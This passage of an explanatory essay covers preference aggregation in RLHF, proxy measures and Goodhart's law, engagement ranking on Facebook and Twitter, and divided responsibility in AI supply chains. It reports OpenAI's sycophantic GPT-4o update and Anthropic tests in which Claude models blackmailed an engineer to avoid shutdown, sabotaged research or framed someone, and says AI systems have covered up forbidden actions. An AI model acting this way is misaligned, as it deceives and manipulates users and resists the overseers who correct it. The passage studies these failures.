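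Dropping the last condition allows the *Borda count*, in which each voter gives an option more points the higher they rank it. This method uses information that a simple majority vote ignores, but it also lets a third option affect the order of the other two and rewards voters who misstate their rankings.

The remaining approach is to ask for more than a ranking. Voters can grade each option "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and the option with the best median grade wins. This meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, but only helps if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". A method can also use numbers for how strongly each person feels, but these only help if one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense.

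### How training combines comparisons

AI developers rarely ask people for complete rankings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, the model writes two responses to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. The developer pools many such comparisons and fits a reward model, a program that gives each response a score *u*, so that the scores predict the raters' choices as closely as possible. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that raters choose response *a* over response *b* with probability

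P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead predicts that 73% of choices will go to the higher-scoring response. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well, while limiting how far it moves from the original model.

The reward model gives a response the same score whoever is asking, and does not account for which rater made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context" and prove that pooling the comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means how often a response wins, averaged over all raters and all the alternatives it could face. Roughly, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted win rate match its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win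 rate, so scores and actual win rates rank the responses in the same order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score.

For example, suppose three people rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Each first place earns two points, each second place one, and each last place none.

| Option | Points from the three who rank A, B, C | Points from the two who rank B, C, A | Borda score |
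|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B wins because all five people prefer it to C, although three of the five prefer A to both B and C. If C is removed, A beats B by three to two. The presence of C therefore decides the result, even though nobody ranked C first and nobody changed their mind about A or B.

In RLHF the candidates are whatever responses the developer chose to show the raters, whereas in an election they are known beforehand. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines the Borda count relative to the mix of responses that the developer samples. In the example, A would come first if C made up less than a fifth of that mix. Raters might see C often just because the untrained model tends to write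 it. The chapter *Aggregation* in Machine Learning from Human Preferences warns that real projects may oversample long or controversial responses, which changes the voting rule without anyone deciding to change it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that every such training objective defines a collective decision rule and cannot be neutral about values.

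The Borda count also loses much of the information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students on low incomes. If 80% of users find the information a slight nuisance and 20% need it to afford a degree, including it does more good on average, but the comparisons go four to one against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from pooled comparisons, however many it has, because a rater who slightly prefers a response may make the same choice as one who desperately needs it.

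Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. In the example, the three people who favour A could falsely rank B last. B's score would then fall to 4, C's would rise to 5, and A would win with 6. A rater in RLHF could do the same by voting for a poor response whenever it is paired with a strong rival to the response the rater favours.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a partial remedy in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or judged by different standards. They used a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of a set of "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. A version that judged each response by the low end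 of its range did so for 13.4%, while its accuracy at recognising helpful responses fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Judging by the low end suits objections about harm, but on matters of taste it would let the raters who most disliked a response determine how it is judged.

### How much the average user can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far this kind of training can fall short of what would serve users best on average. They divide the average utility that users could get from the best possible model by the average utility they get from the trained one. The *distortion* of a training method is the largest value of this ratio across all populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

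They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses *x* over *y* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each user separately. As in the earlier formula for one person's choices, β sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. A user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 73% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99% of the time if β is 5.

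If each user supplies one comparison, then even with unlimited users no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This comes to 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when it is 5 and 5.0 when it is 10, so for larger values it is about half of β. More reliable raters make the guarantee worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. If people waver when they care little and choose firmly when they care a lot, how often they choose each option gives some indication of the strength of their preferences. That information is lost when people always pick their favourite, however slight the difference.

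The proof uses a population in which a minority cares strongly about one option. Suppose β is 5, a fifth of users value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and every other option at 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for A and the majority leans only slightly against it, so A wins about half of its comparisons, as does every other option. The votes therefore don't distinguish A from the other options, although A has an average utility of 0.2 and each of the others has 0.08.

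One method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no permitted alternative would beat on average in head-to-head votes, without scoring the responses. In the example with five voters, this means always choosing A. Standard RLHF does worse. When the trained model is free to choose any response, its distortion is at least about β for large β and at most of the order of β². When the model has to stay close to its starting point, as is usual in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the developer draws the two responses in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion may have no upper limit.

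Gölz and colleagues obtain the exponential result from a case where raters mostly judge responses against one that the starting model hardly ever produces. The scores reflect how each response fares against that rare one, so they are a poor guide to the choice the model has to make. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when raters see the same mix of responses that the model normally writes.

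A worst-case bound doesn't show how often the worst case occurs. Real users might rarely divide into an intense minority and a nearly indifferent majority, and a method with a poor guarantee could beat one with a good guarantee on most populations. The bound also depends on β, which developers would have to estimate for their own raters. Researchers still disagree about typical performance. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a follow-up paper subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", and another that tries to reconcile the method's practical success with its theoretical faults. Judging methods this way also assumes that one person's utility can be added to another's, which Arrow denied.

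### Personalisation

If users want different things, a developer can give them different models. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the simplest case. Half of the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them in reverse. Any policy that treats everyone alike yields an average value of one half, while giving each group its favourite response yields 1.

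Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm learns from one comparison per user and is designed to serve every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with the same mixture for everyone. The advantage depends on choosing groups that are related to their members' tastes. They prove that if the groups are unrelated to taste, the worst-case guarantee is no better than before.

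Coffee suits personalisation because one person's cup does not affect anyone else's. The same is mostly true of whether a chatbot sounds human, so a setting could satisfy both sides of that dispute. A setting would not do the same for guardrails, because people who believe that no chatbot should explain how to build a bomb gain nothing from a version that refuses only them. The residents in Tzeng and Dignum's example who disagree about a polluting factory all breathe the same air, and researchers who use OpenSAFELY's dataset all rely on the same collection of patients. In such cases everyone shares one outcome, so a personal setting cannot help. Giving each user a separate AI agent does not help either if the agents compete for the same resources.

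Machine Learning from Human Preferences calls preferences about what other people receive "nosy", and illustrates the trouble they cause with a paradox from the economist Amartya Sen. There is one copy of a scandalous book and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each may decide about their own reading, Prude's choice puts "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and Lewd's puts "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the rankings form another circle. Letting people decide about their own lives can therefore conflict with a preference that everybody shares.

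### Deliberation and explicit voting rules

When people share an outcome, they can discuss it before they vote. Discussion can help even if they don't reach agreement. If it persuades them that they are arguing about one thing, such as how strict the guardrails should be, their preferences may become single-peaked, and a majority vote will then give a clear result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes has this effect. Deliberation can also reveal trade-offs that a survey misses. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention an experiment in which training a model to be warmer made it less accurate. The many people who asked for both kindness and truth would presumably want to know that. But deliberation takes time, only a small fraction of users can take part, and it may leave a moral disagreement unchanged. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think the dispute over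 guardrails is that kind of disagreement.

Developers can also choose a voting rule instead of inheriting Borda from their training method. *Differential Voting* (2026) builds several classical rules into the training objective, though so far only in small synthetic tests. Developers could choose the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win and would choose A in the example with five voters. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that Copeland comes close to the best among rules without a lottery on two measures of distortion. But once the majorities are settled, Copeland still counts a weak preference the same as a strong one, so it would not help the students who need the Pell Grant.

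A rule can also favour agreement between opposing camps. Community Notes lets users of a social network add corrective notes to posts. It estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's political leanings, adjusts for this, and publishes a note only if it still scores well. A simple majority vote would favour whichever camp had more raters. But under this rule, an accurate note may stay hidden because one side refuses to accept it.

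A developer that chooses a rule openly shows which of the trade-offs in Arrow's theorem it has accepted, though the trade-offs remain, as *Differential Voting* acknowledges. To judge the choice, outsiders would also need to know who the raters were and which responses they saw, since the mix of responses alone changed the winner in the example with five voters.

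## Choosing what to measure and optimise

Suppose a chatbot's users agree that they want truthful answers above all. The developer still has to turn "truthful" into something it can count, such as the share of answers that match a list of known facts, or the share that users mark with a thumbs-up. It then gives each count a weight and trains the model to raise the total. Each count is a *proxy measure*, a quantity that people measure or optimise in place of what they want. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to a pleasing falsehood, so a model can raise its score without becoming more truthful.

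Proxies often work well until someone relies on them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when officials use it for control. *Goodhart's law* is now usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in 2018, any of which could make thumbs-up ratings less reliable. The top-rated answer in a large batch probably owes part of its rating to luck. Friendlier answers may be more helpful within the ordinary range, but extremely friendly ones may not be. If easy questions lead to both high ratings and accurate answers, steering users towards them raises the ratings without making any answer more accurate. Finally, a rater with an agenda can manipulate the score.

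### What the measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when optimising an incomplete measure does harm. They imagine a person who cares about L attributes of the world and builds a machine to improve the world. The person's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states *s* of the world are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives the machine a proxy for U that depends on only J of the L attributes.

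Their first theorem is that if the machine settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above that value, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

Suppose a clinic divides ten hours of staff time between seeing patients quickly and listening to them. Well-being is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, so both have diminishing returns. The clinic starts with one hour on speed and nine on listening, and measures only speed.

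| Hours for speed (measured) | Hours for listening (omitted) | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Optimising speed raises well-being until the even split. After that, well-being falls and ends well below where it started, although speed improves in every row. The harm is harder to notice because optimising speed had helped until then.

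The damage here stops at 3.16 because nobody can spend less than zero hours listening. The second theorem covers worse cases. For any level of utility *u*, however low, fully optimising the proxy leaves the person with no more than *u* if the minimum possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for every *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, this condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and some technical conditions are enough to ensure this.

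The result depends on these assumptions. If well-being were the sum of the two goods, it would be ten however the clinic divided its ten hours, and optimising one good would do no harm. The goods must also compete for the same hours. A clinic that shortens waits by fixing its booking software takes no time away from listening. A firm minimum also limits the loss. If the clinic must keep at least four hours for listening, the optimiser spends the other six on shortening waits, and well-being is 4.45, almost the maximum.

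One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to hold every omitted attribute constant while the machine works, so that any gain in a well-chosen proxy is a real gain. But the machine would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed, which they expect to remain difficult.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy often, but this alone guarantees nothing. The machine could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first review, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The analysis therefore assumes an efficient machine, which reduces an omitted attribute only to improve a measured one. The person then builds the proxy from the attributes with the greatest *sensitivity*, which is the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up. In the first row of the table, the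 sensitivity of speed is 0.50 and that of listening is 0.17, so the clinic should measure speed. At the even split both are 0.22, and the clinic should stop. Utility is sure to rise between reviews if the machine changes things slowly enough for the person to react and does not hinder changes to its objective.

Combining the remedies works better still. If the machine may trade only between the most and least sensitive attributes, with the rest frozen, repeated reviews lead to the best possible state. This is demanding for the person, who must know at every review how much each attribute matters, including those that were too hard to measure.

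A proxy can also fail by rewarding a step on the way to the goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate stage or move on to the goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of that reward at the intermediate stage, the agent gets the highest average score by staying there and never reaching the goal.

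### Facebook's count of meaningful interactions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers measure only the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises at first and then falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes they choose. Facebook tried to measure the quality of engagement in 2018, when it changed the ranking of its News Feed, the list of posts users see when they open the site.

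The change began as an attempt to move away from a cruder measure. On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the new ranking would help people have "more meaningful social interactions". DW's *Zuckerberg to overhaul Facebook news feed* (2018) reported that users had complained of businesses, brands and media crowding out personal posts, and that Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the platform. Mosseri, the head of News Feed, described the aim as helping people connect more with each other and consume less media in isolation, in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018).

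To rank posts by this aim, Facebook gave each post points for how people responded to it. According to the leaked documents summarised in *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, in January 2018 a like earned one point, a reshare five, and a written comment between 15 and 30. Single-character comments earned nothing. Ten comments could therefore outweigh a hundred likes. Comments are often a means to connection, but the formula rewarded them whether the commenters were congratulating a friend or insulting each other.

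Staff had little time to choose the weights. Facebook put together the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note of 21 December 2017 quoted in a CNN Business report carried by KEYT. The note includes the question of how anyone could use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment in that time. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that significant research had led to the change and that the company had tested various versions. She also denied that it was a "sea change", because the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares.

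People who depended on the feed soon adapted to it. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official in 2018 that the ranking rewarded divisive material and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content". In 2019 Facebook's own researchers recorded that political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India said the change had forced them to be more negative to get engagement. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* takes both accounts from a Wall Street Journal investigation, which also found that Zuckerberg had resisted some proposed fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement. Facebook did adjust the formula over time, and by September 2020 a reaction emoji earned between 0 and 2 points.

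After the leak, Facebook defended the change, saying that the ranking aimed to improve people's experience by favouring posts that inspire interactions (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). The documents are good evidence of the weights and of the worries inside the company, but weaker evidence of how much anger the formula added, because politics and publishing were changing at the same time. BuzzFeed had also built its business on viral posts and had an interest in blaming the algorithm.

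### What people click and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, that allowed a cleaner comparison. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, ranked by predicted engagement such as retweets, replies or lingering on a post. The team also collected the ten latest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants rated the posts from both lists in random order. The second list reflects each user's own choice of whom to follow, so differences between the lists show what the algorithm adds.

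Posts chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards a political out-group, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Participants said they wanted to see posts like the algorithm's only slightly more overall, by 0.06, and wanted its political posts less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so someone judging the algorithm by time spent would have thought it was giving users what they wanted.

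Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly twenty posts by that person's answer (yes, no or indifferent) when asked if they wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This list was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Serving each user's stated wishes could therefore reduce people's exposure to opposing views. When the team broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, hostile content fell greatly and this side effect disappeared.

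The re-ranking could choose only from those twenty posts, about half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, so a platform with more posts to choose from might do better. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall. The audit measured reactions to individual posts at one time, and Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found ranking had no significant effect on users' political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

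YouTube users can tell the platform directly what they don't want. In 2022 the non-profit Mozilla tested how much difference this makes, using data from 22,722 volunteers. According to Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. In Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, which also surveyed 2,757 participants, people reported that the controls did not seem to change their recommendations at all. Some resorted to watching videos while logged out.

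YouTube objected that Mozilla had not taken account of how YouTube's systems work, and that the controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. The second objection has some merit, because a user who rejects one football video may still want others, so it is hard for anyone else to say which later recommendations are unwanted.

A 2024 audit by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick found one of the buttons more effective than Mozilla had. Their simulated users watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Pressing "not interested" repeatedly removed on average 88% of that topic's videos from the home page, but had little effect on the suggestions beside a playing video. The difference from Mozilla's 11% may be partly because a program that keeps pressing a button gives a much clearer signal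 than a person who presses it once. Of the 300 American users they surveyed, 44% did not know that the button existed.

### The update that flattered its users

ChatGPT also has feedback buttons, and OpenAI found in April 2025 that it could give this feedback too much weight. On 24 and 25 April it released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

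According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes that each looked beneficial alone probably combined to make a GPT-4o update sycophantic. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The failure shows that adding measures does not necessarily make a model safer, because all the signals affect the same model and a new one can weaken the effect of the others.

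The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured it. The tests it did run generally had good results. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares the results. But OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These are close to the signal it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please raters would probably do well.

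Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality even when A/B results look good, give more weight to expert testers' views, and let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them. It announced these changes a week after the release, before it could know how well they would work. They would have given the testers' doubts more weight in April, but doubts must still be strong enough to justify delaying a product that users appear to like.

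### Training on the test

Once a developer has a test for a fault, it can train the model on cases like those in the test. The score will probably improve, but the fault may remain in situations the test doesn't cover. Anthropic had to decide whether to train this way after publishing tests that put AI models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude 4 models sometimes did.

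*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. The first used about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the model declined to misbehave. The second changed the answers so that the model also reasoned about its ethics and values. The third, called "difficult advice", used quite different examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Misbehaviour in the table is the average over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes.

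| Training material | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

On these scores, the last two methods differ only in cost. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit of a wider range of behaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on these held-out measures, while the advice data gave the best overall result. Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone there, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.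 Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

They conclude that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing it the behaviour alone. However, Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Other evidence also supports their conclusion. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

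*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical training on how to behave can adopt different values, depending on which specification documents they trained on beforehand. Examples may not be enough because the same example of good conduct fits more than one principle, as the tobacco example in OpenAI's Model Spec does for a human reader.

Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The update is a statement of priorities, not an experiment,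 but it covers later models than those in *Teaching Claude Why*. Both can be right, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over much further than other training, on a finite set of tests and mostly on smaller models. They acknowledge that their tests could miss situations in which Claude would still act harmfully.

### How to choose a measure

Optimising for a test can work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, the agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods also reduced the fault on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These faults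 were easier than most because good public tests for them already existed. The design is still worth copying, because using several measures leaves fewer ways to raise the score by damaging something else, and the reserved benchmark shows whether the improvement is real.

Keeping several measures helps less if designers then add them into one total, as the failure of OpenAI's mixture of signals showed. Designers can instead optimise one or two measures and treat the others as limits, like the clinic's minimum of four hours for listening. To decide which limits to set, they can ask what competes with the measured good for time, attention or money. A limit protects only what somebody has thought of, so designers still need people who look at the results without a checklist, as OpenAI's testers did.

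Teams have to keep a reserved measure out of decisions as well as training. If a team builds fifty versions of a model and releases whichever does best on the reserved test, it has optimised for that test by selection, and some of the winner's lead will be due to luck. Teams need to use reserved tests sparingly and replace them periodically. A reserved test should also differ in kind from the training signal. OpenAI's A/B test used different users but measured much the same thing as the training signal.

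The most direct remedy is to ask people what they want. Becca Ricks, who co-wrote Mozilla's study, told Engadget that platforms infer preferences from passive data when they could simply ask. Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely have such answers, because few users fill in surveys or press the relevant buttons. Timing also matters, because a thumbs-up button asks for the user's opinion when flattery is most likely to work. Someone who asked a chatbot whether to leave a job could give more useful feedback a month later. Asking users also leaves out people who are affected by the system but don't use it, such as the targets of hostile posts.

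Asking people can also reveal a fault that a measure can't, such as the patient objections that never reached NHS Digital. If NHS Digital had asked a hundred patients who had opted out whether it could look them up in its register, it would probably have found about ten missing.

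## Dividing the work among teams and suppliers

Even when an organisation knows what it wants to achieve and how to measure it, many people still have to agree and act before anything changes. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, set out to create jobs for unemployed people in Oakland, California, by paying for public works. The programme had money and few opponents, but after several years it had produced little. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) examined what went wrong and counted 30 decision points, which required 70 separate agreements.

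### The odds of a long chain

If the programme needs all 70 agreements, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, its chance of success is p⁷⁰. That is 49.5% when *p* is 99%, and 0.06% when *p* is 90%. A programme can therefore fail even if everyone involved is likely to cooperate.

But people who meet a refusal usually try again. Bowen (1982) extended the model to allow for this and got much more optimistic results. If each step allows *k* independent tries, a step fails only if all of them fail, so the whole programme's chance of success rises to (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)⁷⁰.

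| Chance of success per try | One try per step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.06% | 49.5% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 83.9% | 99.1% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

Bowen also recommended packaging several agreements together, building a bandwagon so that each agreement makes the next more likely, and reducing the policy so that it needs fewer agreements. Packaging helps a great deal, since if ten packages each had a 90% chance of success, all ten would succeed 35% of the time, even with only one try at each. Reducing the policy is riskier when the aim is to honour a preference, because the part that managers drop to win agreement may be the part people cared about.

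Bowen's model suits the steps in a software organisation where failure is obvious. If a privacy lawyer rejects a design or a program fails its tests, the team knows at once and can revise its work. The original multiplication is more accurate for steps that fail silently. Suppose a team allows up to three tries at each step, each with a 90% chance of success, but retries only the failures it notices. If it notices every failure, its chance of completing all 70 steps is 93%. If it notices nine in ten, the chance is 44%, and if it notices half, about 2%. Nobody retried the patient objections that SystmOne failed to send, because nobody knew they were missing. Retrying through the same faulty code would not have helped either, because the tries would not have been independent.

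In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found no empirical basis for the original model's probabilities. Alexander concluded that the paradox depends on the model's assumptions and that the model fits only one special case of implementation. Successful programmes may need organisations that depend on one another, which a model of independent steps leaves out. The arithmetic is therefore a poor way to predict whether a project will succeed, but it is useful for comparing ways to organise one. In the calculation above, noticing failures matters more than making each step slightly more reliable. Software teams can replace the guessed 90% with a measurement, for example by comparing the number of messages one system sends with the number another receives.

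### How the preference drops out of the tasks

Oakland's officials knew their work was meant to create jobs, but software workers may not know what their task is for, because large projects depend on *modularity*. Designers split a system into parts that people can build and change separately, with an agreed interface between them. Since the 1970s, programmers have also tried to hide the details of each part from people working on the others, so that hundreds can work at once without having to understand everything.

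This saves effort, but it means many people's instructions leave out the purpose of the work. A manager who has to implement "do not use my record beyond my own care" might ask one team to add a code to a menu, another to include the code in a nightly file, and a third to delete matching rows from a table. A programmer could do any of these jobs correctly without learning that it concerns a patient's refusal. If the nightly file leaves out some codes, the third team's program still deletes every row that matches, and its tests still pass.

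Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects about the harm their work might do. They acknowledged possible harms, but nearly always thought that someone else should deal with them. One engineer had assembled machine-translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework he used, and he thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for biased translations. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence customers was glad that programme managers acted as a "buffer" between him and the users.

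Dividing the work also meant that some tasks went to people who did not know enough to do them well. A user-experience researcher, who talked to customers, said it was not his role to fill in the ethics assessment. Software engineers, who did not talk to customers, often filled it in instead. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machine produced the images. Some teams had contractors write their *model cards*, which describe a model's uses and limitations.

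In another case, a client asked a team to build what it called "object tracking". One developer watched the client's videos and saw garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night. She worried that the system would record someone taking a break as doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. The task's name did not reflect the workers' interests, and she may have been the only person on the team to look at the videos.

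These interviews show how some engineers reason, but they cannot show how common the attitude is, because they covered 27 people recruited partly through personal contacts. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster reviewed the wider literature and also listed modularity among four common barriers to responsible work on AI. Some of the apparent agreement is repetition, because *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and *No One to Blame* (2026) both cite Widder and Nafus for the claim that divided work dilutes responsibility.

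### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed this *problem of many hands* in relation to computing in 1996. The problem makes failures harder to prevent, because each contributor can reasonably think that prevention is someone else's job. It also makes them harder to repair. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that companies in AI supply chains keep few reliable records across the chain. An injured person may therefore be unable to find out where the failure occurred or who can correct it, while each company can plausibly blame another.

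*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes keeping the last organisation in the chain primarily responsible, while giving suppliers duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. That organisation chose to use the system, but the paper gives three reasons why it may not know about the risks it is supposed to manage. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products work together. In the opt-out case, this would leave NHS Digital answerable for the data it released and TPP answerable for testing whether its software sent the objections.

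### Accountability sinks

Responsibility can also disappear inside a single organisation when a written procedure replaces a person's judgement. Dan Davies calls such arrangements *accountability sinks* in his book *The Unaccountability Machine*. Martin Sustrik's essay *Accountability Sinks* gives the example of a company whose credit cards had room for only 24 characters of a customer's name. When employees pointed out that some applicants had longer names, the business team chose to reject those applicants instead of redesigning the card. The company never told the applicants why. After that decision, the company followed its procedure, and rejected applicants had nobody to argue with.

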